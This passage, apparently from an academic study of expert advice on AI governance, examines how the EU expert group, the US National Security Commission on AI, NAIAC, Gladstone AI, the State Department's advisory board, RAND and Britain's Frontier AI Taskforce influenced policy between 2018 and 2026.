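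Metzinger and Pachl were on the losing side, and no minutes support either account. But Metzinger, a philosopher, and Pachl, a consumer advocate, agree on the main point. Metzinger had also objected before the guidelines were published. He wrote in *AI at the service of society*, his slides for a European Parliament event in March 2019, that no non-negotiable red lines remained and that the guidelines were "strongly industry-dominated". Neither the chairman nor the Commission seems to have answered him in detail. They could fairly have replied that a voluntary document cannot ban anything and that bans belong in legislation.

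The group itself soon moved in that direction. In its June 2019 recommendations on policy and investment, it called for a ban on AI-enabled mass scoring of individuals. In its White Paper of February 2020, the Commission proposed rules for high-risk AI but did not yet list any prohibitions. Two of the group's ethicists complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

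The Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 contained prohibitions, and the final Act of 2024 has a longer list. It bans social scoring by public or private bodies, manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, untargeted scraping of facial images, and most emotion recognition at work and in schools, among other practices. Of the three red lines that Metzinger names, only the scoring of citizens became a ban. The Act excludes military systems, so it does not cover autonomous weapons. It requires human oversight of high-risk systems but does not prohibit AI merely because people cannot understand it.

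The evidence that the expert group brought about the ban on scoring is mixed. The group asked for the ban almost two years before the Commission proposed one, which suggests some influence. The wording is weak evidence, because journalists and campaigners were already using "social scoring" to describe Chinese policy. Dozens of civil-society organisations also wrote to the Commission in January 2021 asking for red lines in the coming law, and members of the European Parliament pressed for the same. Some kind of ban would probably have emerged without the group.

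The group's influence is clearer in the rest of the Act. The recitals cite the 2019 guidelines, and the duties for high-risk systems overlap substantially with the seven requirements. Industry members had kept prohibitions out of the guidelines, which were not binding, but the requirements they had accepted as voluntary became a model for legal duties.

### The National Security Commission on AI

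Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the annual defence authorisation act of August 2018. The commission was to consider how to "advance the development" of AI to meet the country's security and defence needs. Congress listed ethics among the subjects to review but did not ask whether any kind of AI was too dangerous to develop.

The chairs and senior opposition members of six congressional committees chose 12 of the 15 commissioners. The Secretary of Defense chose two and the Secretary of Commerce one. The chairman was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that later sued the commission, also lists the chief executives of Oracle and Amazon Web Services, the head of Google Cloud AI and the director of Microsoft's research labs as members. The others were mostly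 former officials, scientists and investors, including the head of In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that serves the intelligence agencies.

Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle all sought the Pentagon's JEDI cloud-computing contract, worth up to $10 billion, while their executives sat on the commission. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI and in 2022 divided a successor contract, worth up to $9 billion, among those three companies and Google. A recommendation that the military buy more commercial AI was in their interest, but it was also a common view among defence officials with nothing to sell, so the overlap cannot show that business interests shaped the advice. The commissioners had to disclose their finances, and Schmidt's form ran to 38 pages.

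The commissioners opened their final report, in March 2021, by warning that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. They thought China could overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within a decade. Most of their recommendations followed from these concerns. They proposed doubling federal spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion, admitting more skilled immigrants, making more advanced chips at home and having the armed forces ready for AI by 2025.

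The report did address some dangers of AI. The commissioners wanted the United States to state publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from China and Russia. They also proposed risk and impact assessments for AI that federal agencies use, and a task force on legal limits. They declined to support a ban on autonomous weapons, and EPIC criticised them for not proposing binding limits on AI for Congress to enact.

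If the main danger is falling behind a rival, rules that slow development seem to add to it. The commission did not have to argue against such rules, because its remit was already framed around advancing AI.

### EPIC v. NSCAI

The commission worked in private for its first year. By September 2019 it had held at least 13 plenary and working-group meetings and heard more than 100 briefings, without publishing notices, agendas or minutes. EPIC asked for the commission's records and for access to its meetings, and sued when it got neither.

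The government first argued that the Freedom of Information Act covers only agencies, and that a temporary commission with no decision-making power was not one. Judge Trevor McFadden of the US District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The information law defines "agency" to include any "establishment in the executive branch", and Congress had used nearly the same words to create the commission. In the same defence act, Congress had expressly exempted another body, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, from the information law, so it evidently knew how to grant an exemption and had not given the AI commission one.

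After this defeat, the government's lawyers argued that if the commission was an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee, so FACA did not apply. McFadden disagreed in his second ruling, *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He reasoned that the commission could release existing records on request, as the Freedom of Information Act requires, and also meet FACA's openness requirements while it worked.

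The government's lawyers also invoked FACA's exception for committees made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. Congress had made the commissioners federal employees, but McFadden held that they were temporary, because the commission had an end date, and intermittent, because they had other jobs and met irregularly. If the government had won on this point, any agency could have avoided FACA by putting private citizens on the payroll for the life of a panel.

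The judge ordered the commission to announce its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available. The commission began holding public meetings and approved its final report at one of them. The parties settled the rest of the case in July 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021).

The order came nearly 15 months after the commission's first full meeting and nine months before the final report. By then the commissioners had already published an interim report centred on competition with China. Because the commission opened up so late, critics could comment on its recommendations but had little chance to change the framing. EPIC urged binding limits on AI but did not get them.

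The lawsuit was more useful to people who later studied the commission. The released papers include working-group materials, drafts and members' emails. One exchange concerns a footnote in the interim report that sharply criticised the EU's data-protection law. The correspondents' names are redacted, so readers can't tell who discussed the footnote.

### Tracing the commission's influence

Military AI and competition with China were both on the American agenda before the commission existed, so the commission cannot have put AI rivalry there. In its National Defense Strategy of January 2018, the Pentagon treated China as a strategic competitor and promised to invest in military AI. It set up its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center that June. The Trump administration launched a national AI initiative in February 2019, a month before the commissioners first met as a full body.

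The NSCAI has a stronger claim to have supplied policy alternatives. Most panels recommend a policy and leave officials to work out the law, but the commission attached draft legislative text to its final report. According to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*, the executive director, Yll Bajraktari, said commissioners would concentrate on getting specific proposals into the next defence authorisation act. They fit Kingdon's description of policy entrepreneurs. They also had unusually good access, because most had been appointed by the leaders of congressional committees, including those that write the act.

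The wording of later legislation gives some support to this claim. In 2020 the commission recommended a task force and pilot programme for a "National AI Research Resource", which would give academics access to computing power and data. The National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021, created a task force under that name. Researchers at Stanford University had also been campaigning for much the same scheme, which they called a national research cloud. The commission probably helped to fix the scheme's name and form, and the Stanford campaign helps to explain why Congress was receptive.

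The usual evidence that officials acknowledged the commission is a count of its recommendations that became law. *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), a newsletter item summarising an article in *Wired*, reported that Congress had enshrined them in "over 190 laws" in 2021. That cannot be right as worded, because Congress passed fewer than 190 laws in total that year. The figure may refer to separate provisions, but even then we could learn little from it without knowing which provisions the commission had originated and which were already in a bill. Congress also had reason to speak well of the commission because it had appointed most of the members.

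Factors other than the commission may explain the policies themselves. Senators introduced a bill for a coordinated national AI programme in May 2019, before the commission issued its interim report. Others proposed large subsidies for chip factories in June 2020, and the pandemic chip shortage made such spending popular. Both parties were also becoming more hostile to China. Without the commission, Congress would very likely still have spent more on AI and chips, though perhaps later and with less detailed instructions to the Pentagon.

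The commission closed in October 2021. Schmidt then founded and paid for a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Bajraktari ran. This let them keep promoting the commission's proposals without having to meet FACA's openness requirements.

### The National AI Advisory Committee

The same Act of January 2021 required a permanent panel, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), to advise the President and the White House AI office. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, runs it. The remit in NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024) covers American competitiveness, the workforce, legal rights, international cooperation, and whether the national programme deals adequately with safety and security. The committee also had authority to examine frontier AI from the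 start, because its remit includes the state of the science, "including progress toward artificial general intelligence", usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

The Commerce Secretary appoints between nine and 35 unpaid members. Those who serve for their individual expertise must file confidential financial disclosures, and members with a conflict of interest in a matter do not count towards the quorum for it. Of the 23 members in May 2024, 11 worked for companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Anthropic, and another led a software trade association. The rest came mainly from universities and non-profits, and one came from the AFL-CIO, a trade-union federation.

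The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee first met in May 2022 and issued its first report a year later, with 14 objectives and 24 proposed actions. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report* lists the main themes as American leadership in trustworthy AI, research, international cooperation and support for workers. ChatGPT came out while the committee was drafting the report, and the committee set up a working group on the safety of generative AI.

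By October 2023 governments were considering the possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a statement about this risk in May, and Britain was about to hold an international summit on frontier AI. In *NAIAC Public Comment* (2023), the advocacy group Center for AI Policy reminded the US National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) that its remit included progress towards artificial general intelligence.

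That month the committee adopted a two-sentence position, *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023). It said that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI" or crowd out consideration of AI's benefits. The members were giving advice about the policy agenda, not assessing risk. They did not estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe or cite any evidence that attention to one had displaced other work.

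The committee also considered future dangers. In the same month it published *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023), which lists categories of risk, and *Generative AI Away from the Frontier* (2023), in which it called for risk assessments of generative systems other than the most advanced models. All three documents pushed officials to consider more than frontier AI.

Any effect of the statement would most likely appear in President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. The order covered existing harms, such as discrimination and threats to workers, and also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. But this breadth can be explained without the committee, because officials had been working on the order for months, and a year earlier the White House had published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which is almost entirely about existing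 harms.

The committee's own claims also omit the statement. In a summary of its work, NAIAC said the executive order had put many of the committee's recommendations into effect, including chief AI officers in federal agencies, a White House AI council and the recruitment of AI specialists. None of the items listed is about existential risk. The list also includes the National AI Research Resource, which the NSCAI had recommended before NAIAC existed. Two panels can therefore claim the same policy, and adding up such claims would count it twice.

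The committee developed the argument further in *AI Safety* (2024), after hearing expert witnesses. It asked the new US AI Safety Institute to give weight to everyday harms and simpler systems as well as frontier models. One of its better arguments drew on a survey which found that 86 per cent of evaluations of generative AI tested what a system could do, rather than how people used it or how it affected society. A government that relies on existing tests will therefore learn much more about capabilities than about harms in use.

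The same document describes the evidence for catastrophic risk as "for now, largely speculative". The footnote cites two of the 15 experts the committee thanked, both computer scientists known for work on present harms or for scepticism about AI hype. That is thin support for a sweeping judgement, although many researchers would have agreed with it in May 2024. In its best-known work, testing new models from Anthropic and OpenAI later that year, the institute concentrated on biology, cyberattack and software development rather than taking the broad approach.

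The committee met in public almost monthly during its second year, according to its *Year Two Insights Report* (2024). On 28 January 2025, eight days after President Trump returned to office, it approved a report for him on ten priority areas, according to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). The members stressed competitiveness and innovation. In a draft dated 22 January, NAIAC (2025) wrongly told the new administration that Trump had signed the committee's founding Act in December 2019. Congress passed the Act over his veto on 1 January 2021.

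That seems to have been its last public meeting. NIST's web page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, last updated in July 2026, lists no scheduled meetings, and members' names are available only on request. NIST still invites nominations and suggests that members may advise on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The charter runs until September 2028 and calls for at least two meetings a year.

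## 2022 to 2024: contractors and an advisory board assess AI for Washington

In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the US State Department requested two studies of the dangers of AI. It hired Gladstone AI, a four-person consultancy, to write one, and asked the International Security Advisory Board (ISAB), a standing committee of outside experts, to write the other. Both requests came from the part of the department that handles arms control and weapons proliferation. The think tank RAND helped the White House draft President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and probably affected federal policy more than Gladstone or ISAB did.

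### How Gladstone got the contract

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris were running an AI start-up when OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model, in 2020. It convinced them that larger models would soon be far more capable. They left the company and spent about a year doing research and briefing senior defence and security officials in the United States, Canada and Britain, according to VentureBeat, a technology news site. By late 2021 they were also teaching American officials courses on language models and the risks of future ones. They founded Gladstone with Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Department of Defense.

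In GZERO Media's interview *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris said that about a year before ChatGPT, he and his brother came across a State Department team who saw why larger models mattered. The team decided to commission an assessment, and Gladstone won the contract. VentureBeat reported that the contract was worth $250,000 and that the client was the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. Harris dated the commission to October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release on 30 November, but GZERO Media's introduction gives November. The officials may have decided in October and signed in November.

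If Harris is right, the firm may have had its main effect on the policy agenda before it had a contract. The brothers warned officials about a danger, and a team in one department then paid them to study it, a sequence that critics of "consultocracy" would recognise. But Harris is the only source for this account, and consultants benefit from a reputation for spotting problems early. He also told VentureBeat that officials in those years took the risks seriously but were unsure what to do about them, which in Kingdon's terms means they had a problem but lacked policy alternatives.

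### Two hundred conversations

*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) reports thirteen months of work and conversations with more than 200 people, including officials of the American, British and Canadian governments, cloud companies, security experts, AI safety organisations and staff at frontier AI developers, some of them informal contacts. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that he and his co-authors already knew many of the field's main figures and had tried to reach people with every important view, including sceptics of the risks. The team also ran workshops at which weapons specialists from several federal agencies challenged the analysis and recommendations.

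Outsiders offered some criticism of the work at the workshops, but the public couldn't see that criticism because FACA does not cover a contractor's own report. The title page carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' and do not reflect those of the department or the government.

Conversations like these are useful for learning what insiders fear and which controls they think would work, but not for estimating how likely a catastrophe is. The 200 people were not a random sample, and worried people may be more willing to talk. According to CNN, the report included some technical experts' estimates of the chance of an AI incident with global and irreversible effects during 2024. The estimates ranged from 4 to 20 per cent, and the report warned that they were informal and probably biased. No such incident happened in 2024, which was the most likely outcome even if the chance was 20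 per cent.

The executive summary of *Defense in Depth* opens by claiming that advanced AI is creating new categories of risk comparable to weapons of mass destruction. It cites four sources: an earlier survey by the same authors, labelled "Deliverable 2"; a mathematical paper on why many different goals would lead an AI system to seek power; a 2022 tweet by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic; and Senate testimony by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The tweet and the testimony are evidence that people who build these systems were worried. The risk assessment itself is in the earlier survey, because *Defense in Depth* mostly covers what the Red Book called risk management.

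### The remedies and the computing threshold

The authors concentrated on two dangers. Weaponisation covers AI that finds unknown flaws in software, runs disinformation campaigns or helps design biological weapons. Loss of control means that a system becomes so capable that people can no longer contain it. The plan for dealing with them has five "lines of effort":

- interim safeguards: an observatory to track advanced AI, temporary rules for developers, a task force drawn from several agencies, and controls on chips and cloud computing
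- preparedness: training for officials, warning indicators and contingency plans
- research: federal money for AI safety and security work, and technical standards
- law: a new regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, with power to license AI development, plus civil and criminal liability
- international agreements: an International AI Agency to verify that countries comply, and joint supply-chain controls with allies

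The paper uses "breakout timelines" to decide how strict the rules should be. This is the time someone would need to train, from scratch, a model equal to the best in existence. Nuclear specialists use a similar term for the time a country would need to make enough material for one bomb. In the paper's example, regulators would aim to keep everyone outside the regime at least 18 months away from a model equal to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, even on worst-case assumptions.

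That aim can be roughly converted into a limit on chips. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. Doing that in 18 months, or about 47 million seconds, would require about 4.2 × 10^17 operations a second. If a high-end chip of the period sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, that rate would take a little over 1,000 chips, and regulators would have to watch anybody who had more. If researchers then found a training method that needed half as much computing, the limit would drop to about 530 chips. Regulators would have to keep lowering it as methods improved, and the rules would reach more and more universities and ordinary firms. Under the proposal, regulators were expected to set and revise their own thresholds.

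TIME magazine, which broke the story on 11 March 2024, reported harsher proposals from the full document. Under these proposals, Congress would make it illegal to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. The government would also urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights (the learned numbers that make a model work), with prison as a possible penalty.

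The nuclear precedent is visible throughout the plan, in the breakout test, the inspection agency and the supply-chain regime. A co-production scholar would look for its source in the nonproliferation bureau that was paying for the work and the weapons specialists who were criticising the drafts. But OpenAI's leaders had publicly suggested an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency in May 2023, so the comparison could as easily have come from the industry. A client that dealt with employment or discrimination would probably not have bought this plan, whatever its writers believed.

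### The International Security Advisory Board

ISAB advises the State Department on arms control, nonproliferation, outer space, cybersecurity and emerging technology. It meets at least quarterly and opens some meetings to the public, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Its members have scientific, military, diplomatic and political backgrounds. In October 2022 Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary for arms control and international security, asked the board how AI and related technologies would affect arms control, nonproliferation and verification (checking that countries keep their agreements). Jenkins also oversaw the bureau that hired Gladstone.

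The board finished in October 2023, and the department released the 68-page report on 16 November. ExecutiveGov, a news site about federal contracting, lists categories of findings on nuclear weapons, biological and chemical threats, autonomous weapons, supply chains and exports, and responsible state behaviour and human rights. Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023) reported that board members thought AI could help the United States detect and deter hostile nuclear programmes early. They were more worried about biological and chemical weapons, which they thought AI was likely to make easier to develop.

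Much of the board's advice endorsed what the department was already doing. The board urged officials to promote the American declaration on responsible military use of AI, which the department had issued on 16 February 2023, according to *United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It also recommended outreach to other regions. In a U.S. State Department (2024) briefing, Paul Dean, a senior arms-control official, described recent talks in Singapore and Vietnam that covered military AI. These talks are consistent with the advice, but the department was recruiting governments to its declaration and would probably have held them anyway.

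Officials also talked to the industry before they had the report. On 25 October 2023, Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary for arms control, met privately with AI companies and security experts in San Francisco, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Hosts Convening on Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The board's report looks most like support for a position the department had already taken, one of the three uses of expertise that Boswell described.

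| | Gladstone AI | International Security Advisory Board |
|---|---|---|
| Request | October 2022, nonproliferation bureau | October 2022, under secretary for arms control |
| Author | Four-person firm, paid $250,000 | Standing committee under FACA |
| Remit | National security risks of advanced AI | Effects of AI on arms control, nonproliferation and verification |
| Method | More than 200 conversations; workshops with federal weapons specialists | Study by the board's members |
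| Prominent risks | Weaponisation, loss of control | Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; autonomous weapons |
| Prominent remedies | Limits on computing, licensing, liability, a new international agency | Norms for military use, diplomacy |
| Press | TIME, CNN and many others | Mainly publications for federal officials and contractors |

Much of the difference comes from the remits. Jenkins asked about existing weapons and treaties, and AI can help with verification, so the board had reason to write about benefits. Gladstone began with the technology and asked what might go wrong with it. That question leads easily to regulating the companies that build it, which was largely outside the board's subject.

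Gladstone's report was also more newsworthy because it mentioned human extinction in a footnote on its second page and proposed outlawing some AI training. Claims Journal (2024), an insurance trade publication, accurately introduced it as a report that the State Department had commissioned, but readers who never saw the disclaimer could easily mistake the report's conclusions for the department's. The board had a formal role in advising the department but attracted far less attention.

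### Criticism of the evidence and a super PAC

Some of the criticism on social media was weak. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, pointed out that Edouard Harris had once called the "paperclip maximizer" a deep and interesting question. The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an AI system that destroys everything in pursuit of a trivial goal, and Harris's interest in it doesn't make his evidence wrong. William Falcon, who runs the software company Lightning AI, ridiculed the idea that open-source AI could cause an extinction-level event, but he was responding to TIME's account.

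Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI developer Cohere, endorsed a post that VentureBeat took to be about how unscientific the survey was. Someone replied to the post that a Twitter poll would be more representative. The complaint about sampling is fair if anyone uses the interviews to measure expert opinion. The interviewers could answer that they were looking for workable safeguards and had sought out sceptics. On open models, Edouard Harris argued that a developer who releases a model's weights can't take them back if somebody adapts the model into a weapon. Gomez and Falcon both sell AI products, so they had interests in the matter too.

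Beall had recently left Gladstone, and on the day the report came out he launched Americans for AI Safety, which he believed was the first super PAC on the subject. A super PAC is an American campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Beall told VentureBeat that he had initial funding and planned to raise millions of dollars. He praised Gladstone's "academic paper" and said the real work was now to get a first law through Congress.

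Jeremie Harris replied that the super PAC was entirely independent of Gladstone, which had no say in the timing. He said the firm had taken no outside funding and had no ties to organisations with a stake in the result. The State Department had asked it to be a neutral source of technical analysis, as national security agencies often do when they lack the expertise.

Nothing public contradicts him on funding or timing. The claim of neutrality is harder to accept, because the founders had been warning officials about these risks before the department commissioned the study, and the firm's business depended on officials continuing to care about the risks. The department could have predicted the firm's conclusion, though that doesn't amount to misconduct. At this price, hiring a second contractor with different views would have been a cheap way to check the assessment.

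### What became of Gladstone's plan

Gladstone planned to keep briefing Congress and the executive branch in support of the plan. Most of its remedies already had other backers. The Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China on 7 October 2022, the same month the plan was commissioned, and tightened the rules a year later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked senators for a licensing agency in May 2023. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework with an independent licensing body that September. The White House issued its executive order in October, four months before Gladstone delivered the plan. By then, the opportunity for new policy that ChatGPT had created was shrinking.

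Some later measures resemble parts of the plan. In April 2024, a month after Gladstone's report, four senators, including Mitt Romney, proposed federal oversight of the largest models. Their threshold of 10^26 operations came from the executive order and was not based on breakout timelines. In November 2024, the US AI Safety Institute set up a task force with several agencies to test models for national security risks, but unlike Gladstone's version, it had no rules to enforce. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that extended export controls on chips to most of the world and covered some model weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May.

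None of Gladstone's distinctive terms seems to have reached American law, and by October 2026 Congress had created no Frontier AI Systems Administration or anything like it. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had told TIME that the government was very unlikely to adopt the ban on training. The report may have kept the subject in the news and given some officials arguments for remedies they already favoured. That publicity had some value, but any apparent effect on policy could also be due to the other campaigns.

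### RAND and Executive Order 14110

RAND is a non-profit research organisation that has worked for the American government since the 1940s, mostly under contract. Jason Matheny became its president in July 2022 after leading White House policy on technology and national security, according to the U.S. Congress' *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023). He had also served on the National Security Commission on AI. Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist, had worked with him in the White House and moved to RAND the same year.

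President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. In December, Politico reported that RAND had played a large part in writing it. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* describes Politico's findings, as does a hostile letter to Matheny from Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. According to Politico, Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked especially on section 4, which dealt with the safety of advanced models. Matheny had acknowledged days before the signing that RAND was helping. A RAND spokesperson described the help more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

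Both sides therefore accept that RAND contributed to the order but disagree about how much. Matheny's acknowledgement is better evidence than most because it dates from before the controversy. Cruz also compared the order with Alstott's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. By Cruz's count, all six of Alstott's recommendations appeared in the order six weeks later. The apparent match doesn't establish who borrowed from whom, because an adviser already working on the order might well have recommended to senators what he knew the White House was planning.

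The drafts would settle the question, but neither RAND nor the White House has published them. FACA gave the public no right to see them because no committee was involved, and the public cannot file freedom-of-information requests for Biden's presidential records until January 2030. In the same month as the order, the National AI Advisory Committee was debating existential risk under rules that required public meetings. RAND's advice is more likely to have affected the order's text, but the public didn't know about it until Politico's report.

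### What the order required

Section 4 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the President powers over industry for national defence. Companies building the most powerful models had to give the government their safety test results and "other critical information" (quoted in The Foreign Service Journal, 2024). This included their training plans, who held the models' weights, and how they protected those weights from theft.

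Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That is about five times the estimate for GPT-4, so the duty probably covered no model then on the market. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

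Cruz exaggerated when he wrote that the order let officials monitor every company developing or even considering an AI model, because its reporting rule covered only companies above the thresholds. Those companies had to report their work but did not need permission to train or sell a model, so the rule was much weaker than the licensing that Gladstone proposed four months later.

A rule like this would probably have existed without RAND. In July 2023, seven leading AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models and protect the weights. The same month, *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by academics and company researchers, gave 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold. Officials who wanted to make the promises compulsory therefore already had the main elements of a rule. RAND's most likely contribution was to turn them into legal text quickly, and perhaps to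 add details such as the lower biological threshold. This is still substantial influence, because an executive order needs exact wording and officials had only a few months to find it.

Sella Nevo, who directs a RAND centre on biological threats and emerging technology, told VentureBeat that his centre had not worked on the executive order or known about it. He said its report on protecting model weights could not have inspired the security provisions, because the companies' promises came months earlier. He said the centre's other work might have indirectly influenced different parts of the order. Some of that work dealt with screening purchases of synthetic DNA, which the order also covered. Nevo's answer is compatible with Politico's account, because he could speak only for his own centre and Matheny and Alstott were among his co-authors on the weights report.

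### Open Philanthropy and the Horizon fellowships

Politico's larger complaint was about RAND's funding, which included about $16 million in 2023 from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Many effective altruists consider an AI catastrophe one of the most important risks to prevent. Critics object that this concern draws attention away from bias, misinformation and other present harms.

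Most of the money came in October 2023. *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023), a record published by the funder, Good Ventures, describes a $10.5 million gift for Matheny to spend at his discretion. He divided it among a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for China studies and a fund for research on emerging technology. The White House must have been close to finishing the order by then, so this gift is unlikely to have paid for much of the drafting. An earlier gift in April is a more plausible source, but Cruz's letter does not identify who paid for that work.

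An unrestricted gift strengthens people whose judgement the donor already trusts, even though it does not buy a particular finding. Open Philanthropy recorded a further $2.5 million in *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2024), where it explained that Matheny's earlier work, including his time in the White House, had impressed it. Its money also reached newer organisations. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* traced the funding of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy to a think tank that had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy to study AI governance.

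Open Philanthropy funds the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places AI specialists in federal agencies and Washington think tanks, including RAND. Matheny sat on Horizon's board. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* later reported that Cruz also wrote to agencies in 2024 about their use of a law that lets them borrow staff from outside organisations. He argued that fellows could be shaping policy for the benefit of their funders. Working in these offices gives fellows an opportunity to influence policy, but establishing an effect would require evidence that a fellow changed a decision. Cruz's letter to RAND contains no such evidence.

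Cruz's letter is unreliable on some of the connections. It calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but its money came mainly from Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy did have ties to both companies. It had given OpenAI a large grant in 2017, Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president. Cruz also wrote in September 2024 that Matheny was a member of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, although VentureBeat had reported that his term would end in December 2023. Matheny did belong to the trust when Biden signed the order, which regulated Anthropic. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company, but this was still an institutional conflict of interest, and RAND should have disclosed it alongside its role in the drafting.

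Nevo thought the Politico article had a conspiratorial tone, because RAND has given policymakers research and analysis for decades. He said the networks overlapped because effective altruists were until recently among the few people working on AI safety, so almost anyone with long experience had met them. Haas would have called such a group an epistemic community. Nevo is probably right that officials who wanted experienced advisers in 2023 had few others to choose from. That shortage was also a reason to publish the advice, since nobody in a small and like-minded group was likely to challenge its priorities.

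### Revocation

The reporting rule did not last long. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making companies report every quarter, but it never issued a final version. Donald Trump's party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal the order, and he did so on 20 January 2025, hours after returning to office (Fortune, 2025). Two RAND researchers had warned in an April 2024 paper, which Cruz quoted in his letter, that a new president could overturn the order, and they had advised Congress to consider permanent legislation.

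After the order ended, California used the same threshold of 10^26 operations in its own 2025 frontier AI law. The idea of showing models to the federal government returned in voluntary form in June 2026, when Trump asked companies to submit new models for review up to 30 days before release, according to WHQR's *Trump signs order requesting AI companies submit products for government review* (2026).

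## 2023 to 2026: Britain assesses frontier AI inside government

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper that left existing regulators to supervise AI. Ministers thought it premature to regulate the large models behind chatbots. That spring they also promised £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, mainly to secure "sovereign capabilities" and encourage adoption. By November the taskforce had become the world's first government AI safety institute, and Sunak had hosted an international summit on frontier AI at Bletchley Park.

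### How "frontier AI" entered British policy

British politicians had heard about extreme risks from AI for years but had given them little attention. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reports that a House of Lords committee decided in 2018 that the real risks were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. In a 2022 policy paper, the government asked regulators to act on high-risk concerns and not on hypothetical ones.

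ChatGPT and two open letters changed that. The first letter, in March 2023, called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, signed it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the second, a May statement on the risk of extinction from AI. They also met Sunak that month, discussed existential risk with him and argued that Britain could lead a summit. Sunak announced a summit in June, and his government put Hogarth in charge of the taskforce.

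The term "frontier AI" came from researchers and companies. In July 2023 the paper *Frontier AI Regulation* applied it to models that might be capable enough to threaten public safety, and suggested the computing threshold later used in Biden's executive order. The most capable models needed vast amounts of computing power, and the amount was growing about fourfold a year, so a government could regulate a handful of developers and leave everyone else alone. This suited ministers who had just promised a "pro-innovation" policy. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft formed the Frontier Model Forum that summer, and in September the government renamed its team the Frontier AI Taskforce.

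Markus Anderljung co-wrote the history and was also lead author on *Frontier AI Regulation*, so he is describing the success of his own idea. But the dates support his account, and the borrowed wording is good evidence that outside experts supplied the category. Critics objected at the time that the category would concentrate power in a few companies and direct attention to speculative threats.

The government's own assessments came too late to put AI risk on the agenda. Sunak announced the summit before Hogarth had built a research team and more than four months before officials published their risk papers. Those papers could still influence which frontier risks received attention.

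The choice of advisers could also shape the policy agenda. In its first progress report, in September 2023, the taskforce named a seven-member advisory board. Two were AI researchers worried about catastrophe, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. Three came from national security, including the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The others were Matt Clifford, an investor who was helping to organise the summit, and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a senior doctor. None represented workers, consumers or a civil rights group.

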